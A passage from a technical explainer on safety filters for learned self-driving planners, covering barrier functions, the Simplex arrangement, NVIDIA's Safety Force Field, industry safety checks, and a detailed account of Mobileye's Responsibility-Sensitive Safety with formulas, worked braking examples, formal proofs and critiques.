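The engineers choose k. At k = 10 per second, the car may hold its speed until it is 27 metres from the queue, and at 26 metres it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, which matches the earlier calculation. At k = 2, the car must start braking at 35 metres, and the required braking increases more gradually. As long as the car is in the safe region, full braking satisfies the inequality, so the permitted set is never empty.

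Barrier functions suit projection particularly well. If the filter measures the gap between two commands by ordinary distance, finding the nearest permitted command becomes a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The hard part is finding h. The stopping distance provides h for one stationary queue, but Krasowski and colleagues point out that h is much harder to find among moving obstacles, and the work of constructing it can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

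### A complex controller with a simple backup

Projection can fail even when a safe action exists. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave the optimiser without a solution. One remedy is to keep a backup plan. At every step, the filter looks for a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely. If it finds one, the car carries out the first action and stores the rest. If it finds none, the car carries out the next stored action.

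The Simplex arrangement, long established in control engineering, builds the whole system around such a reserve. A complex controller normally drives, but a switch hands control to a simple, trusted controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the system safe. In the braking example, the trusted controller brakes at 8 m/s² in the car's lane, and the switch lets the policy's commands through as long as the car could still stop afterwards. Engineers then have to verify only the trusted controller and the switch, not the policy.

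NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, published a version of this idea for traffic in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019). The method gives every road user a safety procedure, which for a car means braking to a stop while following the road. A car's "claimed set" is the stretch of road and time it would pass through if it braked at any rate between the required minimum and the physical maximum. Before two claimed sets overlap, each road user must begin its safety procedure or do something at least as good. For example, two cars approaching head-on at 20 m/s, each with a stopping distance of 25 metres, must both be braking by the time they are 50 metres apart.

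The proof relies on the fact that a claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure. If everyone starts the procedure before the sets overlap, the sets never overlap and the cars never collide. The guarantee holds only among road users who follow the rule, and Nistér and colleagues acknowledge that a car's safety always depends partly on what others do. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway has no escape if the one in front brakes and the one behind keeps accelerating.

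During lane changes, such a rule limits steering. If a car cuts in closely from the left, the filter requires it to brake and forbids it to steer further right, though it may still steer back to the left. The car in the right-hand lane must not steer left. Nistér and colleagues also consider a slow, crowded motorway, where a car has to move diagonally into the next lane before it is fully clear of the car behind. A filter that required a sufficient gap either lengthwise or sideways would forbid this, because the merging car briefly has neither. The Safety Force Field permits the merge because it checks the full shapes of the two claimed sets.

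### Tests on a pendulum, a drone and cars

Krasowski and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of masking, replacement and projection, using the tasks of balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated drone steady against random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and gave all three methods the same safe region.

No filtered agent left the safe region, while the unfiltered ones were still leaving it after training had settled. On the drone, replacing actions with random draws gave the highest average reward of the three and overruled the policy less often than projection. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and agents trained with it outscored the average unfiltered agent. All these scores were measured with the filter running, and the Snake agents got worse once it was removed.

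The result is weak guidance for cars because neither task includes a second moving object, and a random draw that suits a drone would make a car's braking jump between 4 and 8 m/s² ten times a second. Krasowski and colleagues expect their findings to apply to real systems, since engineers often represent a complicated system as a simple model plus a disturbance term. In traffic, however, that term would have to include other drivers' choices, which vary far more than a bounded push on a drone.

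Their survey of work up to 2023 lists 18 studies of such filters in driving, two of which used a physical vehicle. One of those vehicles was an F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale model racing car. The two driving comparisons in the survey had different results. In one, from 2022, a car with masking reached its goal less often than one with projection, perhaps because the masked car had only three actions to choose from. In the other, a 2021 study of adaptive cruise control, the system with masking learned slightly faster.

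Researchers have since tried to choose better substitutes for unsafe actions. The filter that Jin and colleagues proposed in 2025 checks several steps ahead. If the policy's course would become unsafe within that horizon, the filter simulates what would happen with the safety check in force, updates its estimates of each action's value, and uses them to pick a substitute. Every action still goes through a final, ordinary safety check. Even short horizons could be enough to find the best route, but the tests used grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square.

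### The checks around learned planners on the road

Companies that put learned planners into cars have all had to decide how to check the planner's output before it reaches the steering and brakes. Their recent documents describe how these checks are set up in much more detail than the limits they enforce.

Waymo says a separate layer can validate trajectories because its main model produces an explicit description of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, in addition to a neural network's internal signals. However, the component of the model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the model misses a pedestrian, the error could reach both the plan and the check. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not say whether it has its own perception. The company says the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so a proof like the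 one for the water tank would have to cover a learned component. Waymo gives no formal guarantee in these documents.

Waymo relies on its road record instead. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, it reported a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This is strong evidence about the cars' safety, but it cannot show how much of the reduction comes from the validation layer. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that pure end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has the longest head start.

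NVIDIA surrounds its learned planner with a conventional software safety system called Halos. The planner can come from Alpamayo, a family of open models that reason about a traffic scene step by step. In June 2026 NVIDIA described the Halos guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that stay within defined bounds, and listed automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning among them. Of these, emergency braking can overrule a planner, but a warning is useful only if a human driver is there to receive it.

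The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software at what NVIDIA calls Level 2++, advanced assistance that a human driver has to supervise. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani calls the conventional half of that software a parallel "classical safety stack", which provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. This looks like Simplex, but Kani does not give the rule for when one system takes over from the other, which is the subject of a Simplex proof.

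For driverless cars, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" alongside Alpamayo but does not specify them. The company relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has assessed its safety management planning for such cars. NVIDIA has therefore published an architecture for the current system but no formal guarantee. The Safety Force Field had a proof, but neither the June 2026 description of Halos nor the robotaxi page mentions it, so its guarantee cannot be assumed to apply to the cars now on sale.

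Less information is available about Tesla. Axios groups it with Wayve and Waabi as a developer of end-to-end networks and reports that its system relies on cameras alone. The article centers on a competitor's criticism. It describes no filter or formal guarantee, and it does not make clear whether a separate check follows the network.

Mobileye is the exception, because it has published a formal model and says that its current systems use it. Its driverless system, Mobileye Drive, is still largely in testing. Mobileye (2026) reports that the system accounts for more than 60% of the valid permits in Germany for testing Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within their approved area. The planner is partly learned. Mobileye said on an earnings call in early 2026 that it trains its planning engine by self-play reinforcement learning, the technique used in the Tartu simulator. RSS is fixed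 logic, which Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes as a set of core safety principles that the system doesn't need to learn. According to Mobileye's summary of the rules, if the car gets too close to the one in front, it brakes until the safe distance is restored or it stops.

Mobileye places a slower reasoning layer above the planner. According to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, this layer can make the car more cautious or more willing to give way, but it issues no steering or braking commands. Waymo's vision-language model is too slow for real-time control and only provides hints about unusual scenes.

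Mobileye claims that under RSS, a car that keeps the safe distances and responds properly when they are breached will never cause an accident. This guarantee covers only driving decisions. Mobileye treats perception failures separately and tries to make them rare by using one subsystem with only cameras and another with radar and lidar. Outside auditors have not confirmed the mathematics. Mobileye (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD, an inspection company, recommended its safety management system in March 2026 after a year-long review, but the review covered the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities.

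The guarantee also depends on what the car may assume about other road users. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike could shoot out at any point. A car that allowed for this would have to crawl and would block the street, and no human drives that way. RSS therefore assumes limits on how other road users behave and plans for the worst case within those limits. Mobileye wants regulators to set them.

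## Safe distance and proper response in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed RSS because they believed nobody could establish a self-driving car's safety by counting miles. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They argued that society would accept self-driving cars only at about a thousandth of that rate, or one per billion hours, a target they based on airbags and aviation standards. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles by 2026, less than 1% of that distance.

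Even 30 billion miles without a death would not show that a car causes fewer than one death per billion hours. A car with exactly that average rate has a 37% chance of driving a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, without killing anyone. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 90 billion miles without a death. Any change to the planning software restarts the count, because the new version may contain a new fault. Simulation doesn't solve this, because a simulator that predicts one policy's accident rate correctly may still fail for the next, if that policy very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

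The strength of this argument depends on how safe the car must be shown to be. By the same arithmetic, comparing a car with human drivers takes tens of millions of miles, and Waymo has already driven that many. Road statistics can therefore support a claim that a car is several times safer than human drivers, but not that it is a thousand times safer.

Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) argues that because RSS can be proved correct, testing only has to confirm that the software matches it. This argument applies only to driving decisions. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers software bugs and hardware failures, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed testing perception separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

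### Five rules for careful driving

No car can guarantee that nobody will ever hit it, since the only sure way to avoid being boxed in by traffic is to stay parked. RSS aims lower: the car should never cause an accident. Its basis is the duty of care in tort law, the law of compensation for harm, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this duty into five rules:

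1. Never run into the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when cutting in.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, and never take it by force.
4. Take extra care wherever something blocks the view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first two rules set the distances that everything else depends on. The other rules extend the same method to priority at junctions, hidden road users and other drivers' mistakes.

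Some ways of making such rules precise are useless. If a car interpreted the rule about cutting in to mean that it may change lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust their speed, it would never change lanes in dense traffic and would hold up everyone behind it. Other interpretations are impossible to verify, because an action that looks harmless now could make a crash unavoidable much later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that checking the present situation is enough.

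### The distance to the car in front

The safe distance behind another car is the gap that still prevents a collision if the front car brakes hard without warning. The formula needs the rear car's speed v, the front car's speed u and four parameters:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
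| b | Braking that the rear car guarantees after the response time | 6 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car | 8 m/s² |

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. For half a second the rear car does not react, and in the worst case it happens to be accelerating at 3 m/s², which takes it to 31.5 m/s. It then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops too. The safe distance is the rear car's total travel minus the front car's:

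d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

| Part of the worst case | Term | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel in the response time at its original speed | vρ | 15.0 |
| Extra travel because it is accelerating | ½aρ² | 0.4 |
| Rear car's braking distance from 31.5 m/s | (v + aρ)²/2b | 82.7 |
| Front car's braking distance from 30 m/s | −u²/2B | −56.3 |
| Safe distance | d | 41.8 |

The rear car must therefore keep about 42 metres away, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. According to Mobileye, driving instructors teach a gap of two to three seconds, which is 60 to 90 metres at this speed. The difference between the two cars' braking distances accounts for about 26 of the 42 metres. If the obstacle ahead is stationary, there is no front braking distance to subtract, and the safe distance rises to 98 metres. If the front car is travelling at 40 m/s, it needs 100 metres to stop, so the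 formula gives a negative number and RSS sets the safe distance to zero.

The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, does this by considering how the two speeds can compare over time. Because b is smaller than B, the rear car loses speed more slowly than the front car, so once it is the faster of the two, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

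The formula fails when the rear car brakes harder than the front car. If the rear car brakes at 10 m/s² and the front car at no more than 5, with everything else unchanged, the rear car stops after 65 metres and the front car after 90, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by 1 metre during the response time and by another 1.6 metres before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed, so cars that started 2 metres apart would collide.

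Two cars heading towards each other need a different formula, since both have to stop. RSS assumes that each accelerates during its response time and then brakes, and it requires harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road. Suppose both are doing 15 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the car in its proper lane brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 6 m/s², the safe distance is 84 metres. The same formula covers a driver ahead who suddenly reverses towards a parking space. Under RSS, as in most people's judgment, the car behind is not automatically to blame for that collision.

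### Sideways distance and the start of danger

RSS measures a car's position along and across the lane, so it treats a bend as a straight road. It measures sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane therefore has no sideways speed in these coordinates, even though it is getting further from the centre.

Cars constantly drift a little within their lanes, so their sideways speed is almost never exactly zero. RSS therefore counts a car's sideways speed as zero if the car returns to its position before straying by μ/2 to either side, where μ is a small margin.

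The safe lateral distance again comes from a worst case. Both cars accelerate sideways towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until that movement stops, and at least μ must remain between them. If neither car is moving away from the other at the start, the distance is

d = μ + s(p) + s(q), where s(x) = xρ + ½aρ² + (x + aρ)²/2b

Here p and q are the speeds at which the two cars approach each other sideways, and a and b now stand for sideways acceleration and braking. For example, with a margin of 0.1 metres, a response time of half a second, acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and braking of 0.8 m/s², two cars holding their lanes need only 16 centimetres between them. If one is changing lanes toward the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.4 metres.

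A situation is dangerous only if the distances along and across the road are both unsafe, because two cars can touch only if they are close in both directions. When one car overtakes another, the two have no gap between them along the road, and when one follows another in the same lane, they have no gap across it. If one unsafe distance were enough, ordinary overtaking and following would count as dangerous.

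The danger threshold is the moment at which the present spell of danger began, which is when the second of the two distances became unsafe. That distance determines what the cars must do, and RSS calls this the proper response:

| How the situation became dangerous | During the response time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One car came too close behind another | The rear car may accelerate by at most a | The rear car brakes by at least b until the distance is safe or it has stopped |
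| Two cars came too close head-on | Each may accelerate by at most a | Both brake until they have stopped |
| Two cars came too close sideways | Each may accelerate sideways by at most the sideways limit | Both stop moving sideways, and neither may then move towards the other |

When one car is following another, the front car also has a duty, which is never to brake harder than B.

The motorway merge into an 18-metre gap shows how the two distances combine. At 30 m/s and with the parameters above, the self-driving car would need 42 metres both in front of it and behind it. The distances along the road are unsafe before the merge begins, but there is no danger as long as the car stays in its own lane. If it starts to move over at 1 m/s, danger begins when 1.4 metres remain between its side and a car in the next lane. Since the sideways distance was the last to become unsafe, the proper response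 is to stop moving sideways, and the car does not have to brake. In a gap of 100 metres, the car could keep a safe distance at both ends, and the merge would never become dangerous.

### Why the cars never collide

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one on a single-lane road is by induction over time. It assumes that no car drives backwards and that the front car never brakes harder than B.

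1. Before the rear car sets off, it has not hit anything. RSS forbids a stationary car to set off while the distance is unsafe, so its journey begins at a safe distance.
2. While the distance remains safe, there is no collision, because cars that touch are not at a safe distance.
3. Suppose the distance becomes unsafe. Just before that moment it was safe, and by definition this means that the rear car can still use its full response time, brake at b and stop without touching the front car. RSS requires it to do exactly that.
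4. The braking ends when the distance is safe again or when the rear car has stopped. A stopped car must wait until the distance is safe. Either way, the cars are back at step 2, and the argument repeats for the rest of the drive.

The set of safe distances has the same function in RSS as the winning region has in the water tank's game, but RSS finds it with only a formula that uses the current gap and speeds, without a backward search.

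Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to roads with several lanes by applying it to every pair of cars. A dangerous situation now ends when the distance between the two cars, either along or across the road, becomes safe, or the cars may stop approaching each other in one of those directions. If all cars give the proper response at all times, there are no collisions.

This result depends more on other drivers than the one for the single-lane road does. There, the rear car can avoid hitting the front car as long as the front car respects one braking limit. When two cars drift sideways toward each other, both have to stop drifting, and the theorem doesn't apply if one of them keeps going. The fifth rule partly covers this case by requiring the other car to brake or steer away if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else.

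### Treating other cars one at a time

Under RSS, a self-driving car considers each road user separately, works out the limits that the proper response to that road user sets on the car's acceleration, and then obeys all the limits together. For the 63 nearby objects in the Tartu simulator, this takes 63 comparisons per decision. The work grows linearly with the number of objects, whereas it grows exponentially for a shield computed in advance.

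The limits calculated separately for each nearby car are compatible with one another. Suppose a car is too close to a braking car in front, while another car is too close behind. With the parameters above, it must brake at no less than 6 m/s² because of the car in front and no more than 8 m/s² because of the car behind. It can meet both limits because b is smaller than B. Sideways limits are compatible too. If the car has close neighbours on both sides, it may not move towards either, so it drives straight on.

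Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how a small change to the rules would break this property. If a car also had to speed up a little whenever another approached fast from behind, a car that needed to brake for one ahead would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which would take far more computation and a different proof. RSS avoids the problem by making the rear car responsible for the gap.

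At junctions, "sideways" means a different direction on each road, so a car between two routes could be required both to continue straight along the first and to keep to the centre of the second. The rules for junctions therefore express every response as braking along or across the car's own route. If another driver's route is unclear, the car checks all the possible routes. A car park has no lanes to measure against, so a car there responds by braking while roughly holding its current curve.

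### What theorem provers have checked

The original proofs are short arguments on paper. Hasuo warned that such proofs can contain human errors, especially in complicated traffic situations, and called for software to check them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) does this for part of RSS using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In its model, a controller can pick any accelerations RSS allows, two cars move accordingly, and the cycle repeats any number of times.

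"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proves that no sequence of permitted choices leads to a collision, both for one car following another and for two cars meeting head-on. For the following car, the proof shows that after every cycle, the rear car would still stop behind the front one if both braked immediately, the rear car at deceleration b and the front car at deceleration B.

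They also proved that the safe distances are as short as possible. If the cars start any closer together, some behaviour within the assumed limits ends in a collision. In the 42-metre example, safely shortening the distance would require changing a parameter or the required response.

Strauss and Mitsch then translated simple controllers into Python and proved that, ignoring rounding errors, the programs can reach only states that the model allows. KeYmaera X also produced a monitor that compares a running program with the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun its proper response, and its car hit the one in front. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

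These proofs leave out sideways movement, including lane changes and reckless cutting in. They don't carry over to it directly because a car has to stop and change gear before it can go backwards, but it can switch sideways direction without pausing. Strauss and Mitsch named the lateral case as future work. Their model also ignores tyre friction, has only two cars, and uses the same braking rate for both cars in the head-on case. The prover has therefore confirmed the mathematics behind the first rule, but the theorem for multi-lane roads still depends on the 2017 pen-and-paper argument. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) added a framework for proofs about junctions, and in its experiments a condition derived this way was safe without being overly cautious.

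Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied a similar stopping-distance condition to a neural network that drives on a single-lane motorway. Their proof holds for any length of time, and the car's reaction time and braking force may vary within bounds. It also covers collisions from behind, which the car must avoid by accelerating away from the follower. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues excluded this kind of duty from RSS, but it causes no contradiction here because the proof involves only one other car.

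The proof did not match the simulator it was meant for. In the written specification, the "brake" command always slowed a moving car, but in the simulator's default setup it only lowered a target speed by one step. A car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 would receive a new target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with direct control over braking, and their analysis still found 538 examples of unsafe behaviour. In one of them, the network failed to avoid a crash that braking would have prevented. The theorem was correct, but it could protect the car only if something made the network meet the theorem's condition and if the "brake" command always slowed a moving car.

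### Rules written by hand, for filtering and for measuring

People write and prove the rules in RSS, whereas an algorithm computes a shield. For each kind of traffic situation, they write down a condition and a proper response, then prove that the response prevents a collision whenever it begins while the condition holds. Hasuo requires the condition to be instantly checkable, meaning that it may refer only to present quantities such as positions and speeds.

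Hand-written rules avoid the enormous tables that limit shields, and they apply directly to continuous speeds and distances. A regulator can also read them and dispute a particular number. However, an RSS rule covers only the type of situation for which somebody wrote and proved it, while a shield covers every state in its model. Where no rule applies, the policy drives without this protection. Hasuo expects that a complete set of rules for all driving would take an enormous effort.

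The two methods also define minimal interference differently. A shield blocks an action only if no later behaviour in its model could guarantee safety. The RSS distance is the shortest safe distance for a car that responds by braking, but a car that could also swerve into an empty lane might safely follow more closely. When swerving would be safe, standard RSS can therefore restrict a car that a well-modelled shield would not. Hasuo mentions a later extension that allows swerving and is therefore less restrictive.

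RSS fits the Simplex arrangement when used as a run-time filter. The policy drives while an RSS condition holds, the proper response takes over when the condition is about to fail, and the policy regains control once the condition is restored. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes each vehicle as a black box subject to a contract. The contract does not depend on the policy's training objective.

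Intel's open-source RSS library leaves the policy more freedom than a complete takeover would. It calculates a response to each object around the car separately, then combines the responses into one set of limits on acceleration along and across the road. While the situation is safe, the library doesn't check the policy's proposed action, because the safe distance already allows for the worst permitted action during the response time. In a dangerous situation, the policy may still choose any action within the limits. In the driving simulator CARLA, one component uses the library to calculate the limits and another applies them to the vehicle's commands.

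The library does not implement all of RSS, so a car that uses it has only the guarantees of the implemented rules. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* lists evasive manoeuvres as not yet implemented, so the software cannot respond when a driver without priority fails to stop at a junction. The library also assumes that cars at a junction are always too close sideways, which makes it more cautious there than the theory requires.

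Analysts can also use RSS to assess a recorded trip by calculating how far the gap was above or below the safe distance at each moment. Hasuo points out that the simplest alternative, the smallest gap during the trip, ignores speed. A gap of 20 metres is generous in a car park but less than half of what RSS requires in the motorway example. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the rules to the US road-safety agency's catalogue of situations that lead to crashes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts them to assess driving services that run outside the vehicle.

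Measurements of this kind need only positions and speeds, so they also work for human drivers. Mobileye has proposed a driver-assistance system that brakes gently as soon as a human driver comes closer than the safe distance. Ordinary automatic emergency braking, by contrast, applies full braking only when a collision is imminent.

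## Being blameless and preventing harm

Mobileye's promise that a car following RSS will never cause an accident depends on what counts as causing one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their definition on the duty of care. Courts decide what "reasonable care" means case by case, and its meaning changes with social norms. RSS uses an exact test instead, holding a road user responsible for an accident if they failed to give the proper response before it. When nothing blocks the view, every collision has at least one responsible party, because two road users who both respond properly never collide.

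Critics objected that such a rule protects manufacturers from liability more than it protects people from injury. Shashua (2017), who runs Mobileye and is one of the three people who devised RSS, called this a misunderstanding in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*. He replied that human judgment includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and that RSS covers both. His main evidence is the rules on priority and evasion.

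### Priority and the duty to evade

At a junction, the proper response depends on why the distance between two cars was safe just before the danger began:

| Why the distance was safe | What the cars must do once it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The car without priority could still stop before the other's route | That car brakes, and the car with priority may drive normally |
| One car was ahead, and the other could stop behind it | The car behind brakes, even if it has priority |
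| The cars would reach the crossing point at different times | Both brake |

Suppose a car has a green light, but another driver has run the red and is stuck in the junction. Under RSS, the car with the green light must stop if it has room, and it is responsible for the crash if it does not. Mobileye concedes that the stuck driver may then bear no responsibility under RSS, although most people would partly blame that driver. Mobileye defends the rule by saying that RSS never clears the self-driving car when people would blame it.

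The fifth rule applies when another road user fails to respond properly. The self-driving car assumes that the other road user will continue behaving the same way, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends the danger. If there is one that begins within the limits the car must keep to around everyone else nearby, the car has to carry it out. According to Shashua, it may break traffic law to do so, for instance by crossing a solid line. It may not swap one collision for another that looks less severe, because the car could be missing something important, such as a baby in the back seat.

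This duty is limited because the manoeuvre must also respect RSS's general limits on acceleration. At the sideways limit of 0.2 m/s² from the earlier example, a car driving straight needs more than three seconds to move one metre to the side. Raising the limit to 2 m/s² cuts this to one second. But RSS also uses this limit to calculate the safe lateral distance, so the gap required between two cars holding their lanes would grow from 16 centimetres to 1.85 metres, more than many roads allow. In practice, the car will mostly have to evade by braking.

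### A pedestrian steps out on red

A pedestrian is standing at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If they step out when the car is closer than that and it hits them, the car is not responsible.

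A cautious human would brake anyway. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 m/s, or 50 km/h, and the pedestrian is 8 metres away by the time the brakes can act. Braking at 8 m/s² cannot prevent the collision, but it lowers the speed of impact to about 30 km/h, which could save the pedestrian's life. RSS, as defined in the 2017 paper, permits this braking but doesn't require it. The car has priority, so it may drive normally, and the duty to evade applies only if some manoeuvre avoids the collision altogether. The policy or a separate emergency brake therefore has to supply the braking.

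The cautious human might also have slowed down earlier after seeing the pedestrian looking at a phone and drifting towards the kerb. RSS sets priority by road type and traffic lights, and has no rule about where a pedestrian is looking.

### A child behind a parked car

Mobileye calculates how slowly a fully cautious car would have to pass a row of parked cars. A child who runs out at 10 km/h may come into the camera's view only when the car is 0.3 metres from the child's path. A car moving at 1 m/s needs more than 0.4 metres to stop, so it would have to pass the whole row at less than 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about being boxed in by traffic, which a car can avoid only by staying parked.

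RSS avoids this by limiting what the car must expect from people it cannot see, but its two main accounts set different limits. In the 2017 paper, the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run into its path. It has to respond only once the child is visible. Mobileye's analysis of pre-crash scenarios is stricter. There, the car escapes responsibility only if it meets all of these conditions:

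- its speed was reasonable for the road;
- it did not accelerate after the child came into view, and it braked until it stopped or hit the child;
- between first sight and impact, its average speed was lower than the child's.

The last condition is hard to meet. A child running at 10 km/h covers 1.5 metres in about half a second, and a car with a half-second response time has barely begun to brake by then. The car's average speed over that time is almost exactly its initial speed, so it is blameless only if it was passing the parked cars at about 10 km/h or less. A car travelling at the limit on a 30 km/h street could be blameless under the 2017 paper but responsible under Mobileye's later conditions.

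A cautious human would drive slowly past a school when children are leaving, or after a ball has rolled into the road, and would keep further away from the parked cars. The 2017 paper allows the assumed limits to depend on the place and the conditions, so a regulator could set stricter limits near schools, but the ball would need a separate rule.

### A swerving car reveals a stopped one

A self-driving car is following another at a safe distance when the lead car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stopped car. Suppose the stopped car comes into view 42 metres ahead, the safe gap at 30 m/s in the earlier motorway example. The self-driving car travels 15 metres before it reacts, then brakes at 6 m/s², and still hits the stopped car at 24 m/s, or 86 km/h.

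Neither of the colliding cars is responsible. The stopped car did nothing wrong, and RSS lets the following car assume that the lead car is keeping a proper distance from whatever is in front of it. The lead car broke that rule but was not in the crash. The following car's only remaining duty is to respond once it sees the obstacle, which includes steering into the next lane if that would not cause another crash.

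Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to how people drive. Even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² with no reaction time needs 45 metres to stop from 30 m/s, and they observe that drivers commonly leave much less. Some instructors teach a three-second gap, which would put the stopped car 90 metres ahead. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in exactly that distance. A human driver reacts more slowly and might still hit the stopped car, but could also look past the lead car and notice brake lights further up the road.

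Crashes like this one would not happen if everyone followed RSS, because the lead car would have braked behind the stopped car instead of swerving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the general result by induction on the distance between two road users. Any two that are 10 centimetres apart can see each other. If two that are further apart cannot see each other, a third road user must be between them and responding properly to both. Each of the two therefore has to respond to the other as if it were visible. So everyone behaves as though nothing blocked the view, and the earlier no-collision theorem applies.

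The written proof covers only views blocked by another road user, not those blocked by a building or a fence. The theorem's condition that "everyone" follows the rules also includes pedestrians, so it would apply only if a child looked before running into the road.

### Obligation and permission

RSS includes both things a car must do and things it may do, and ordinary temporal logic, which engineers use to specify shields, cannot distinguish them. In that logic, if p always holds then p holds now, but a driver can be obliged to do something and not do it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, therefore translated part of RSS into a deontic logic, a logic of obligations.

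Their logic gives every possible future a value. One action dominates another if it turns out better whatever the other road users do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The two central ideas are then:

- A car *ought* to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A.
- A car *may* ensure A if it is not the case that it ought to ensure not-A.

RSS can be read as permitting assertive driving without requiring it. A car may begin a lane change before the other driver has made room, provided that it breaks no obligation by doing so, but it may also always wait for a perfect gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to produce agile driving, yet on this reading a policy trained to be timid would comply fully.

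The translation also exposed a problem with the third rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote it as a duty on every car not to take the right of way. But a car sliding into a junction on a wet road can't stop, so under this version it had a duty to make everyone else give way, which it can't do. They replaced this with a duty not to proceed unless the others have given way, plus a duty on the whole group to let somebody go, since otherwise all the cars could wait forever. They left out the rules on limited visibility and evasion because they considered them too vague to formalise. The 2017 paper does define both mathematically, though it doesn't specify important numbers.

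Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism concerns crashes between other people. RSS compares the self-driving car with each road user separately, so it has no rule about what two others do to each other. If the self-driving car brakes repeatedly for no reason, the driver behind may brake too, and a third driver may run into the second. They argue that RSS does not require the self-driving car to refrain from bringing this about. In their logic, not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so RSS permits the car to facilitate the accident.

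The formal result is narrower than the example. In this logic, a car brings about an accident only if its action guarantees one, and repeated braking does not, because the third driver could have kept a safe distance. The example still counts against Mobileye's claim that RSS never clears a car that people would blame. As long as the first car never brakes harder than the assumed maximum, it has met its duty to the car behind, but most people would still say it helped cause the crash. Shashua himself said a safety model must rule out a similar chain of events, in which an aggressive merge makes the car behind swerve into another lane and hit someone.

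### The Safety Force Field

Nistér and colleagues guarantee only that a car using NVIDIA's Safety Force Field will not contribute to an unsafe situation, which is very close to what RSS promises. The resemblance led to a dispute, in which Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* complained that reading NVIDIA's paper felt like looking in a mirror, and that NVIDIA had earlier backed out of a proposed partnership on safety.

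The two models assign duties differently. Under RSS, the duty depends on which distance became unsafe last, and often falls entirely on one car. The Safety Force Field requires both road users to act before their claimed sets overlap. A car would therefore seem to have a duty to brake for the pedestrian who steps out on red, even when it is too late to avoid hitting them. The Safety Force Field also works without lanes, and NVIDIA's examples are car parks and roads with missing markings.

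### The competent and careful driver

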